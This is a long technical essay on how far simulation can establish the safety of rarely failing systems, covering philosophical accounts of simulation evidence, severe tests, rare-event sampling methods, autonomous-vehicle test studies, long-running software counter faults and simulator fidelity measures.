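Ramón Alvarado thinks simulators are instruments, like thermometers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. People need theory to design a simulator and they use simulators in experiments, but a simulator is neither a theory nor an experiment. It is a built device, and like any device it can work badly.

This view is attractive because it explains why a simulator needs its own record of accurate results. Alvarado and John Symons deny that sound physics and excellent engineers automatically make the station's simulator trustworthy. Similarly, we trust the rules of arithmetic, but before we trust a person's sums we want to know how often that person gets them right.

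A simulator used to estimate a failure rate needs to be calibrated. Engineers calibrate a thermometer by checking it against known temperatures, and the check covers only the range they tried. They could check the station's simulator against known failure rates, perhaps those of a large fleet of pumps or of older stations that failed once in 20 or 50 years. But the new station may fail only about once in 5,000 years, which is far outside that range. Reproducing the older stations' rates is a useful check on the simulator, but it doesn't calibrate the simulator for a rate as low as the new station's.

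Juan Durán and Nico Formanek take a more relaxed position, computational reliabilism, which holds that people may trust a simulation if its process yields trustworthy results most of the time. They can judge this by the methods and expertise that went into the simulation, without understanding its inner workings. Being right most of the time is good enough for many purposes, but it is a poor standard for predicting rare failures. If 2% of real stations would be lost and the simulator predicted that all would survive, it would be right about 98% of them and wrong about the only ones that matter here. Alvarado objects that users of a technical device need to know how it fails as well as how often it works, which seems right for the owners.

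### Whether simulation needs its own theory of evidence

Eric Winsberg has argued that simulation requires a new account of how people justify its results. He describes the knowledge that simulation produces as downward, motley and autonomous.

"Downward" means that modellers usually start from an accepted theory, and the result gets some of its credibility from that theory. The station's simulator, for instance, starts from the physics of heat and electricity. "Motley" means that the result also depends on many things the theory does not supply, such as the length of the time step, constants fitted to data, programming tricks and hardware. "Autonomous" means that nobody can justify the result by comparing it with observations alone, because people tend to use simulation where observations are scarce.

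Frigg and Reiss reply that ordinary models have the same three features. For example, physicists work with the liquid-drop model of the atomic nucleus on paper, and it too involves approximations and fudge factors. Frigg and Reiss add that the features do not make a result credible, since real-business-cycle models in economics have all three and economists do not generally consider them trustworthy. Winsberg told them that he had never offered the features as a justification, only as facts that a theory of simulation must explain. Frigg and Reiss divide what remains into the familiar questions of validation and verification.

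Winsberg answered that simulation is new because it has all the features at once. He also doubts that the two questions can be separated in practice, since modellers sometimes choose equations partly to cancel errors in the calculation. Frigg and Reiss accept that modellers work on both questions together, but insist that the questions are distinct. According to Durán's *Computer simulations in science and engineering* (2019), Paul Humphreys thinks simulation is new because it is displacing humans from the centre of science, as computers can solve models that people cannot and have become the superior authorities in a growing number of fields. Humphreys also considers it new that no person can know everything relevant about how a run reaches its result.

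One of Frigg and Reiss's concessions matters much more to the station's owners than the novelty dispute does. If a model that can be solved exactly gives a wrong prediction, its assumptions must be at fault, but if a simulation does, the fault could be in the assumptions, the calculation or both. A simulation can also give the right answer because two errors cancel. Suppose that hourly steps understate the battery's wear by 10%, while an ageing constant fitted to ten years of data overstates it by about as much. The simulator will match those ten years well, but the errors may no longer cancel in year 40, when an old battery is running low more often.

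### Adequacy for a stated purpose

Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz made a more radical argument in the journal *Science* in 1994, that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system, if those words mean establishing that it is true. Natural systems are open to outside influences, and modellers never know all the inputs. A prediction may fail because of something outside the model, and when one succeeds, a different model might have predicted the same thing. The support a model gains from agreeing with observations is therefore "inherently partial", and good past performance does not guarantee good performance later. A station that stands outdoors for 50 years is an open system in this sense, because dust, salt and animals can get into it and its climate may change.

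Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, thinks it is a mistake even to talk of partly confirming a model. Modellers usually know from the start that some of their assumptions are false, so they cannot sensibly set out to confirm the model as a whole. They can instead test whether it is adequate for a particular purpose. Parker defines a model as adequate in a type of use if people who use it in that way are very likely to achieve their purpose. This depends on the users, their method and the circumstances as well as on the model. For example, users may succeed with a flawed model by correcting its known biases, or fail with an accurate one because it is too complicated for them to interpret. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* describes a similar approach in climate science, where scientists gave less weight to some models, or excluded them, when estimating future warming but not when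 estimating certain other quantities.

Judging a model by its adequacy for a purpose is a good answer to the complaint that no model is true, because the owners only need a simulator that gets the chance of loss right to within, say, a factor of two. But it doesn't give them evidence that their simulator is that accurate. Testing adequacy directly means using a model many times for its purpose and checking the results, which is easy enough for a model that forecasts the output of wind turbines. For the station, it would require the true 50-year loss rates of several designs, and the owners turned to simulation because nobody has those figures. Waiting to see what happens to their own station would hardly help, because it has a 99% chance of surviving if the simulated loss probability of 1% is correct, and a 97% chance if the real figure is 3%.

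The remaining option is to test the simulation indirectly. Parker's example is a model of how radioactive material would spread from a damaged reactor. Nobody wants to test it directly, so scientists might check how well it reproduces the spread of other substances in other places. If those places are flat and the reactor stands among hills, even an excellent match is only weak support for the model. The station's engineers could compare their simulator with records from shorter missions and milder sites, but they would also have to allow for how those conditions differ from the station's.

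### Severe tests

The value of a clean simulated record depends on what the simulator would have shown if the station were unsafe. Parker (2008), in *Computer simulation through an error-statistical lens*, builds on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test. A hypothesis passes a severe test only if it would probably have failed had it been false. For a simulation, this means that the simulator would have been unlikely to give the results it gave if the hypothesis were wrong. Parker complained that much model evaluation does little more than compare simulated output with observations. A better approach would be to list the typical errors and look for each one.

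Suppose the station may have a hidden flaw that would destroy it on average once in 1,000 years. If present, the flaw has about a 4.9% chance of destroying the station within 50 years, nearly five times the total risk that the owners accept. Before any runs, the engineers put the probability of the flaw at 10%. They then simulate 14,900 station-years and see no losses. For simplicity, assume also that the simulated station almost never fails from any other cause.

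If the simulator represents the flaw, the probability of such a clean record when the flaw exists is:

e^(−14,900/1,000) = e^(−14.9) ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁷

Without the flaw, the probability of a clean record is close to 1. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior odds of the flaw, 1 to 9, by the ratio of the probability of a clean record with the flaw to the probability without it. The clean record therefore lowers the engineers' probability that the flaw exists from 10% to about 4 in 100 million, which practically rules it out.

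If the simulator omits the flaw, a clean record is equally likely whether or not the real system has the flaw. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the probability of the flaw stays at 10%, even after another million clean simulated years.

In practice, the engineers may not know which case they are in. Let r be the probability that the simulator represents the flaw, supposing that the flaw exists. If the flaw exists, the probability of a clean record is then about 1 − r, since the simulator would almost certainly show a loss if it represented the flaw. The engineers' remaining suspicion is:

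0.1(1 − r) / [0.1(1 − r) + 0.9]

| Probability that the simulator represents the flaw (r) | Suspicion after 14,900 clean simulated years | Suspicion after a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.11% | 0.11% |

For the values of r in the table, nearly all of the benefit comes from about the first 7,000 years. After that, the engineers can reduce their suspicion further only by raising r, which means learning more about the station and adding what they learn to the simulator.

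This is where simulated and observed years differ most. If real stations of this design had run for 14,900 years at the real site without a loss, that record would practically rule out the flaw, even if nobody had thought of it. A real station has all its own flaws, while a simulated one has only those that follow from what its makers included. The simulator can still reveal a flaw they never suspected. For example, if they modelled the radio's heat and the way heat dries a seal, it can show that the radio ruins the seal.

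The engineers can check part of this by planting a known defect in the simulated station, such as a pump that sticks in the cold, and seeing whether losses appear. If no losses appear, the clean record was not a severe test even for that defect. If losses do appear, r goes up for similar defects, but how much is a matter of judgement. The engineers cannot use this method to check for defects that nobody has imagined.

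### What simulation can do without confirming safety

Simulation is often better at showing that a design is bad than that it is good. Suppose the engineers run 200 full-length histories and lose ten stations. If the simulated chance of loss were 1%, they would expect two losses, and ten or more would occur only about once in 25,000 batches of 200. The design has therefore failed under the engineers' own assumptions. Those assumptions might be too pessimistic, perhaps because they leave out wind that blows dust off the solar panels. But each simulated loss comes with a sequence of events that the engineers can trace and check, which a run without losses does not provide. If the station died because a cold pump drew too much current, they can put a pump in a cold chamber and measure the current.

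A simulator can also be less accurate when it is used to compare designs than when it is used to estimate an absolute failure rate. The engineers can run two designs through the same simulated weather. If the weather table contains too few storms, both loss probabilities will be too low, but the better design will probably still have the lower one. Parker discusses a real case in which Haasnoot and colleagues used a fast, simplified model to screen and rank water policies for the Rhine delta up to the end of the century. They could not test its long-range predictions directly, so they checked it against past observations and more complex models, and asked experts whether its responses to changes such as altered dikes were plausible. A ranking can still be wrong if an error affects one option more than the other. For example, a simulator that ignores the radio's heat will make the station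 design with the radio closest to the pump look better than it is.

Finally, simulation can reveal consequences of accepted facts that nobody had worked out. In Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, pieces of two colours on a chessboard move according to how many neighbours share their colour. Schelling found that even mild preferences for similar neighbours produced complete segregation. The philosopher Mark Bedau argues that, for some complex systems, the only way to find out what happens is to "crawl the causal web", following each small cause to its effects. A simulator can do this for the station, and might show that after three dark weeks in year 31, both pumps restart together and draw more current than the ageing battery can supply. Every fact behind that failure was already recorded, but the engineers could then see how they combine and stagger the restarts.

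## How simulated time is made to run faster than real time

A convincing trial of the 50-year station would take about 14,900 station-years without a loss, and the owners need the result before the station starts work. Engineers can speed up a simulation by running its clock faster, skipping hours in which little happens, or steering the runs towards failure. The gains range from about twentyfold to several hundred thousandfold, but for the largest gains engineers usually must already know something about how the station fails.

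### Faster clocks and parallel runs

A simulated hour takes as long as the computer needs to calculate it. If that is 3.6 seconds, the simulator runs at 1,000 times real time, and 100 such machines finish the trial in under two months:

14,900 years / (1,000 × 100) = 0.149 years ≈ 54 days

In that time each machine computes about three 50-year lives, at 18 days each. With 298 machines, one for each life, the trial would take 18 days. Adding more would not shorten it, because the program must finish each year of a life before starting the next. An engineer with enough machines could instead divide the trial into 14,900 single years and run them all at once, but then no simulated station would be more than a year old.

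Running the clock faster assumes that its speed does not affect the outcome. This is true of equations for heat or battery charge, but less certain for control software, which may contain timeouts or tasks that normally finish in a certain order. The simulator has to supply such software with simulated time and keep everything else in step with it.

The control software also needs computing time of its own. Butler and Finelli extended their calculation for flight computers to tests that run faster than real time. The expected wait for one failure is then:

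D = RKt / P

R is the testing time per input, K is the number of inputs the system handles per unit of time in real use, t is the length of the mission, and P is the permitted probability of failure. The table gives results for a 10-hour mission with P = 10⁻⁹ and R fixed at 0.1 seconds.

| Inputs in real use (K) | Expected test time (D) |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
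| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

Butler and Finelli doubted that this would help with many real-time systems. Testers cannot choose the input rate, K, and a digital flight control system handles about ten inputs a second or more. Designers also tend to use all the computing power they have, so a system that handles fewer inputs per second usually spends longer on each one. The time per input, R, then rises as K falls, and the test time hardly changes. Testers must also check whether each answer is correct, which often makes a test slower than real operation.

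The station might be an exception. If its controller makes one decision an hour, and each takes a tenth of a second to simulate, the formula gives about 51 days for a station that only just meets its requirement. If the controller has to respond ten times a second, and each response still takes a tenth of a second to simulate, the wait is 5,000 years again. Simulation can be sped up a lot when the controller runs on a small, low-power chip, because a workshop computer can run the same software much faster, but a controller that relies on a large neural network may allow very little speedup.

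Driving software can still be slow to test in simulation. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the open-source driving system Autoware for about 3,500 laps of a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. This took around 936 hours on several 36-core cloud machines, an average of 16 minutes per lap. They gave the software the true positions of the other vehicles instead of simulating the car's cameras, which would probably have taken longer.

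### Skipping uneventful time

A simulator that advances hour by hour spends most of its effort on calm weather. An event-driven simulator jumps straight to the next event that matters. If storms arrive at random at a constant rate λ, the program can draw the wait until the next one from a random number U between 0 and 1:

T = −ln(U) / λ

If storms come once every 400 hours on average, a draw of U = 0.3 puts the next storm 482 hours away. The program calculates the battery's charge and the pump's wear for all 482 hours in one step, then simulates the storm in detail. The station spends 95% of its hours in calm weather, so this could make the simulation up to 20 times faster.

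The shortcut is safe only if the single calculation covers everything in the skipped hours that could cause a loss, then or later. For example, if dust settles on the solar panels in calm weather and the calculation leaves it out, every simulated storm will begin with clean panels.

Many tests of automated cars skip most of the driving and simulate only a few dangerous seconds, such as when another car cuts in. According to Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, most test methods depend on two assumptions. The first is that driving software is "rational", meaning that if it passes a hard test it will also pass easier ones. The second is that software which completes a manoeuvre from one starting point would also complete it from every intermediate point. Most of the eight open autopilots they tested lacked these properties. A car might therefore brake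 well for a close cut-in but badly for a gentle one, and testers who left out the gentle one would miss the problem.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Testers cannot assume that ordinary driving will be uneventful, because they are still trying to find out whether the car can handle it.

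### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes rare conditions common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so:

1. Write down the real probability p(x) of each possible set of conditions x.
2. Choose another distribution, q(x), that makes failures more common, and draw n sets of conditions from it.
3. Run the simulator on each set and record whether the station fails.
4. Give each failure the weight p(x)/q(x), which is small if q made those conditions much more common than they really are.
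5. Add up the weights and divide by n.

As a formula, with I(x) equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise:

estimate = (1/n) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × I(xᵢ)

On average, this gives the same answer as plain sampling, as long as q gives a nonzero probability to every set of conditions that could cause a failure.

For example, let x be the temperature in the station's battery box, measured in standard deviations from its mean, and suppose that the battery fails if x exceeds 5. If x follows a standard normal distribution, the probability is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The relative error of an estimate from n plain runs is √((1 − p)/(np)), where p is the failure probability. A relative error of 10% therefore takes:

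n ≈ 1 / (0.1² × 2.87 × 10⁻⁷) ≈ 350 million runs

Now let the engineers draw x from a normal distribution centred on 5 instead of 0. About half of the draws are failures, and each failure has the weight e^(12.5 − 5x). A draw of exactly 5 adds 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ to the sum and a draw of 6 adds only 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, while a draw of 4.8 adds nothing because the battery survives. The number of runs needed depends on how widely these contributions vary. Their mean square is e²⁵ times the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 10, which is 6.68 times the square of the failure probability:

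n ≈ (6.68 − 1) / 0.1² ≈ 570 runs

The same precision now takes about 600,000 times fewer runs. But this is an easy case, with only one variable and a known point at which failure begins.

A whole simulated life is much harder, because its weight is the product of the ratios p/q for every step. Suppose the engineers double the chance of a storm in every hour, from 1% to 2%. The weights still average 1, but their mean square grows by about 0.5% with each simulated hour and reaches about 10¹⁹ after a year. Nearly all the histories then have weights close to zero, and the estimate depends on a few rare histories that the simulation will probably never produce. To avoid this, engineers have to change the odds sparingly, at the moments when it matters most.

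### Accelerated tests of automated cars

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to direct the simulated vehicles around a car under test. Most of these vehicles behaved like those in recorded traffic, but at selected moments one of them made a dangerous manoeuvre. The team weighted the results to correct for how much more often this happened than in reality. Crashes are so rare that a network learns little from ordinary driving, so the team trained it only on moments when a crash was a real possibility. In one training experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps.

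On a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed about once in 300 tests with the hostile traffic and once in 6 million with natural traffic. The table shows how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%.

| Setting | Tests with natural traffic | Tests with trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated 400 m highway, two lanes | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated 25 km highway, three lanes | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
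| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on the Mcity track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

In the track tests, a real car drove on an empty track and reacted to virtual vehicles. Nobody could have driven it 25 million times, so the natural-traffic figures for the tracks are calculated.

In one variant that failed, Feng and colleagues collected the training data with the same traffic policy that the network was learning. The crash rate rose sharply during training, but the resulting tests underestimated how often the car would crash in natural traffic, so more simulated failures do not always improve the estimate. They define "unbiased" as agreeing on average with their own simulation of natural traffic, so any bias in that simulation remains.

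Several of the same researchers have since developed the method into a proposed independent safety test, first in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) and then in the two-part version of 2026. At each moment, the program multiplies the natural probability of every manoeuvre a nearby vehicle could make by the estimated chance that it would cause a crash, and adds up the results for each vehicle. It then makes dangerous manoeuvres more likely only for the vehicle with the highest total.

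The estimated crash rate for Autoware was 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, about 1,000 times the average human driver's. The test also revealed a previously unknown fault that left the car stuck in a roundabout, and Autoware's developers then fixed the fault. A car that crashes about once in 330 miles would also crash often in plain simulation, so the result is better evidence about Autoware than about the method's ability to measure very low crash rates.

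The method has a weakness that matters more for safer cars. The program estimates the chance of a crash using a model of a human driver in place of the car under test. If the car has trouble with a situation that a human would handle easily, the program may not make that situation more likely, and it will then come up in the test only about as often as in natural traffic.

Other recent work from Michigan uses these rare events to improve cars rather than to measure their safety. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) describes training on near misses as well as crashes, and reports a 90% improvement in a vehicle's safety performance at Mcity. Near misses are about a thousand times more common than crashes in simulated testing, so they provide much more training data.

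### Splitting and subset simulation

Splitting is a way to reach rare failures without changing any probabilities. Engineers choose a measure of how close the station is to being lost, such as the energy left in its battery, and mark a series of levels on it. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) applies the method to communication networks. For the station, it would work as follows:

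1. Start M histories and count how many reach the first level.
2. Save the complete state of the simulator each time a history gets there.
3. Start M new runs from the saved states, with fresh random draws, and count how many reach the next level.
4. Repeat this until the last level, which is the loss of the station.

If Sₖ runs reach level k and there are K levels, the estimate is a product of fractions:

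P ≈ (S₁/M) × (S₂/M) × … × (S_K/M)

Suppose a kind of loss has a probability P of one in a million, and the engineers set six levels so that one in ten runs starting from each level reaches the next. Plain simulation would need about 100 million runs for a relative error of 10%. With splitting, if the runs are independent and there are M of them per level, each level adds about 9/M to the squared relative error. Six levels add 54/M, so the same 10% error requires an M of about 5,400, or 32,400 shorter runs in total. *SCARCE* (2026) gives the general rule that the computation needed for methods of this kind grows with the logarithm of 1/P rather than with 1/P.

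Subset simulation also multiplies the chances of reaching each level from the one before, but it works on the simulator's inputs instead of its saved states. It takes a set of inputs that reached one level, changes it slightly at random, and keeps the change if the new inputs still reach that level. Repeating this produces a chain of related examples, which are used to estimate the chance of reaching the next level. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) also describes adaptive splitting, which sets its levels during the run, typically by keeping a fixed fraction of the most advanced histories.

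Splitting suits an ageing station better than importance sampling. According to *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026), importance sampling is much harder to automate when the future depends on how long a component has already lasted. Splitting copies the station, including its worn pump and old battery.

Splitting works well only if the station approaches a loss in stages that the engineers can measure. For example, a battery that runs down over three dark weeks passes through every level. But if a software fault disables a healthy station without warning, there are no earlier levels to measure, and splitting finds the loss no faster than plain simulation.

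### Failure regions that the sampler misses

In the battery example, suppose the battery also fails in extreme cold, when x is below −4.5. The probability of this is 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, so the total probability of failure is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. The engineers know only about overheating, so they centre their draws on 5. After 570 runs they get an estimate of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ with a reported error of about 10%, but the true figure is about 13 times as high.

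The estimator is still mathematically unbiased, because about one draw in 10²¹ would be cold enough to kill the battery, and its weight of more than 10¹⁵ would make up for all the estimates that were too low. In practice nobody will ever see such a draw. The engineers calculate the reported error from the same draws, so it does not reveal the problem.

Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, prove a general version of this result and show it happening with standard software methods that search for failures automatically. In a test with two variables, a simple search that settled on a single centre gave estimates about 50% too low, usually with a reported error below 5%. Adaptive splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*,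 explain that subset simulation can have the same problem because its chains of examples can get trapped in one part of the input space. Their version keeps examples in several directions at each level.

The engineers would need only about 940 runs to cover both failure regions with a 10% error in the total, if they drew half their samples around 5 and half around −4.5. For certain neural networks and other predictors whose structure is known, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020) show in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* how to find the most probable point of each separate failure region and centre some of the draws there. The station's engineers have a harder job, because they first have to discover that the cold region exists.

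Arief and colleagues' certifiable method gives a guarantee even when the engineers have not mapped the failures exactly. It first tries out a batch of conditions and uses the results to draw a boundary that is certain to enclose every failure, along with some harmless conditions. It then finds the most probable points inside the boundary and uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of the whole enclosed region. If μ is the true failure probability, the guarantee is:

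P(estimate < (1 − ε)μ) ≤ δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, for example, the estimate has at most a 5% chance of being more than 10% too low. It may be much too high, but an overestimate is safer than an underestimate. The number of runs needed grows only slowly as failures become rarer.

The guarantee requires a known input distribution and a property called orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if a certain wind and depth of snow destroy the station, a stronger wind with deeper snow must destroy it too. If the station survives one combination, the method can therefore treat any milder one as safe. But if the station lowers its mast in a gale and leaves it up in a strong breeze, the breeze may be more dangerous than the gale, and the guarantee no longer holds. In Li and colleagues' experiments, autopilots passed hard tests and failed easier ones, which is a reason to doubt that driving software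 has this property.

### What acceleration removes from a long life

Short runs are easier to spread over many machines and to steer towards failure, so accelerated testing tends to use many of them. Liu and colleagues, for example, started a new test after every lap or crash. Restarting is reasonable for studying how a car reacts to traffic, but 3,500 separate laps are not the same as one car driving 3,500 laps without a restart.

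A simulation made of single years, each starting with a new station, would miss slow changes that add up over decades. If a temperature sensor drifts by 0.01 degrees a month, it will be wrong by 6 degrees after 50 years, but in this simulation the error would never exceed 0.12 degrees. The simulation would also miss long-term wear and anything that gradually builds up in the control software's memory.

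A Patriot missile battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed because of such a build-up on 25 February 1991. According to a 1992 report by the US General Accounting Office, the system counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count using a 24-bit number. One tenth has no exact binary form, so each tick introduced an error of about a ten-millionth of a second. After 100 hours of continuous running:

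3,600,000 ticks × 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ seconds ≈ 0.34 seconds

The clock error was enough to shift the radar's search area for an incoming Scud missile by 687 metres. The battery did not engage the missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The Army had not expected Patriots to run continuously for long periods. Corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. A million simulated engagements would not have revealed the fault if each began with a system that had just been switched on, because the clock error after one hour is only about 0.003 seconds.

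The Boeing 787 had a fault that took even longer to appear. In a 2015 airworthiness directive, the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that a software counter in the aircraft's generator control units would overflow after 248 days of continuous power. Each unit would then switch to a failsafe mode. If all four main units had started at the same time, the aircraft would lose all its alternating-current power, even in flight. The period matches a common type of 32-bit counter that counts hundredths of a second:

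2³¹ / 100 seconds ≈ 248.6 days

Boeing found the problem in laboratory testing before it caused an accident, and the directive told airlines to switch the power off periodically. In both cases, a tester who suspected the counter could set it close to its limit and see the result within minutes. If the station's engineers don't suspect a particular counter, they need at least some runs that cover all 50 years without a restart, using the real control software and number formats. They can then start shorter runs from the saved states of these aged stations. A simulator that replaces the software with a simplified model of its decisions would probably miss faults like these, however long it ran.

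Physical parts wear out in a simulation only according to the rules that the engineers have written, which usually come from tests on real parts. Accelerated ageing tests speed up the wear itself, often with heat. For many chemical processes, the Arrhenius equation gives the acceleration:

acceleration = e^[(E/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

E is the activation energy, which measures how strongly the process responds to temperature. k is Boltzmann's constant, and the temperatures are in kelvins. Suppose the station's pump seal works at 20°C and engineers age copies of it at 80°C. With an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, the seal ages 111 times faster, so 50 years of ageing take about 165 days. If the true value is 0.5 electronvolts, the seal ages only 29 times faster, and the same test covers 13 years.

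Heating a seal in an oven may cause damage that would never occur at 20°C, or fail to reproduce damage that has another cause, such as repeated freezing. But because the seal is real, it can crack for a reason nobody had thought of.

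## What it means for a simulator to be statistically faithful

Faster computing produces more simulated years, but the simulator's errors recur in them, so the station's owners need to know how closely its output matches reality. "Matches" can mean several things. Engineers could feed in last year's recorded weather and see whether the simulated battery follows the real one hour by hour, which tests whether the simulator reproduces a single history. They could chill the real and simulated pumps to the same temperature and compare their currents, which tests whether the simulator gives the right output for a given input. They could compare distributions, such as how often the real and simulated batteries fall below half charge. Or they could compare one number, the probability of losing the station within 50 years.

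The owners care most about that last number. Nobody can check it directly, so engineers have to check the others and argue that the result applies to it too.

Even comparing outputs for given inputs can be difficult when the system includes complicated software. Li and colleagues point out that many autopilots do not give reproducible results, so a real manoeuvre may differ from a simulated one because the autopilot itself varies rather than because the simulator is faulty.

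### Passing one test and failing another

Suppose storms fill 1% of the hours at the station's site. They start about once every 400 hours and last four hours on average, and each stormy hour has a 75% chance of leading to another. The station fails if a storm lasts 40 hours, because its battery runs out. About 1,096 storms strike in 50 years, and the chance that one of them lasts that long is:

1,096 × 0.75³⁹ = 1,096 × 1.34 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 1.5%

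Now suppose the simulator draws each hour's weather independently, with a 1% chance of a storm. Its hourly weather has the right distribution, so engineers who compared only the hourly frequencies would find nothing wrong. But the probability of 40 stormy hours in a row is 10⁻⁸⁰, so no simulated station will ever fail in this way.

A simulator can also respond correctly to every input and still give the wrong failure probability. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, write an automated car's failure probability θ as a sum over types of scenario:

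θ = Σ θᵢ × Opᵢ

Here θᵢ is the probability of failure in scenarios of type i, and Opᵢ is their share of the operational profile. The station's simulator could have every θᵢ exactly right and still get θ wrong because its weather table contains too few storms.

A simulator can also match the real failure rate while getting the causes of failure wrong. Suppose 1% of simulated stations fail in storms, while 1% of real ones fail because a pump freezes. If engineers then fit a bigger battery, nearly all the simulated failures disappear but the real ones continue. Zhao and colleagues warn that real and simulated tests can give similar estimates of risk while detecting very different failures.

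### Risk estimation fidelity

The same researchers propose a way to measure how well a simulator reproduces one chosen failure probability, which they call risk estimation fidelity. Let θ̂ᵣ be the estimate from real scenarios and θ̂ₛ the estimate from simulated ones, calculated by the same method. For two small numbers ε and α, the simulator achieves (ε, α) fidelity if:

P(|θ̂ₛ − θ̂ᵣ| < ε) > 1 − α

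With ε = 0.02 and α = 0.05, this means more than 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than two percentage points. The difference has three parts:

θ̂ₛ − θ̂ᵣ = (θ̂ₛ − θₛ) + (θₛ − θᵣ) + (θᵣ − θ̂ᵣ)

The symbols without hats are the true probabilities in the simulator and on the road. The outer brackets contain the sampling errors of the simulated and real tests, and the middle bracket contains the simulator bias.

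In Zhao and colleagues' worked example, a "failure" is a near-miss. A car has 17 near-misses in 500 road scenarios and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones. Each estimated near-miss rate θ̂ has a variance of about θ̂(1 − θ̂)/t, where t is the number of scenarios, so the difference between the two rates has a standard deviation of about 0.0088. Zhao and colleagues treat the difference as normally distributed around its observed value and calculate the probability that it lies within 0.02 of zero.

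| Simulated tests | Simulated rate | Road rate | Probability of a difference within 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 near-misses in 2,000 | 2.25% | 3.4% | 0.83 |
| 102 near-misses in 4,000 | 2.55% | 3.4% | 0.91 |
| 58 near-misses in 2,000, after improving the simulator | 2.9% | 3.4% | just over 0.95 |

The simulator passes on the third attempt. Doubling the number of runs helped mainly because the simulated rate happened to be closer to the road rate. The extra runs barely changed the standard deviation, most of which comes from the 500 road scenarios.

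They then run the improved simulator on 50,000 scenarios and get a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. This interval is for the simulator's rate and could easily be mistaken for an interval for the rate on the road. The road data alone give an estimate of 3.4%, which lies outside the simulator's interval, and are compatible with rates from about 1.8% to 5.0%. A tolerance of two percentage points is also large for a rate of 3.4%, and would be useless for a station that may have only a 1% chance of loss. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that relative error often matters more in real safety cases.

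The method is least reliable where failures are rare. If a car fails in one scenario in 10,000, a sample of 500 road scenarios has about a 95% chance of containing no failures. A simulator that wrongly made failure impossible would also produce none. The two estimates would agree exactly, the variance formula would give zero for both, and the simulator would pass with apparent certainty. Zhao and colleagues warn that a small real sample will generally contain no failures, and that a simulator that is inaccurate in a similar way may then pass the check. Two prototype stations that each run for five years without a loss would be such a sample.

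A failed check is more informative because it suggests that the simulator is inaccurate or the real sample is unrepresentative. To show that a simulator is faithful, engineers would have to combine the comparison with evidence about its physical models and the quality of its development. Zhao and colleagues leave that Bayesian argument to future work. They also recommend repeating the check with new road data once the car is in service, which would be too late for the station.

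They add that developers may tolerate simulated failures that never happen on the road, but missing a real hazard could be catastrophic. Li and colleagues describe how a driving test can fail a good car when a simulated vehicle cuts in too late for any car to stop, or pass a reckless one when the light is green and the road is clear.

### Failure records with missing detail

Any comparison between a simulator and reality also depends on what people recorded. Salako and Muhammad describe a hypothetical log in which a car's safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed dangers. If a simulator produced four needless interventions and no missed dangers, its total number of errors would match the log, but it would have failed to reproduce the more dangerous kind.

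Salako and Muhammad calculate how much this detail matters to an assessor who uses conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the worst case. The detail makes no difference if no failures have occurred, but it can matter enormously after one.

In one example, an assessor starts out 90% sure that the monitor fails at most about once in ten billion decisions. The monitor makes about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions, which gives 95% confidence that it meets a certain failure limit, and then fails once. If the log doesn't record the type of failure, the assessor calculates that roughly 10¹⁰ more correct decisions are needed to restore that confidence. If the log records the type and the assessor takes it into account, the number rises to about 10¹³. The supposedly cautious calculation from the coarser log therefore underestimates the evidence needed by a factor of about a thousand.

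The gap can even be infinite. Suppose the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor would fail only by intervening needlessly, never by missing a danger. In the worst case, a single missed danger then proves that the monitor is bad, and no amount of later success restores confidence. If the log doesn't record the type of each failure, the assessor can repeat the calculation for every possible mix of types and keep the lowest confidence. Two unlabelled failures give three possible mixes.

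Some details cannot be recorded. If the monitor brakes and no accident follows, assessors cannot tell from the log whether braking was necessary. They have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, sometimes by simulation, so the "real" record may contain a simulator's errors.

### A correction for the simulator's error

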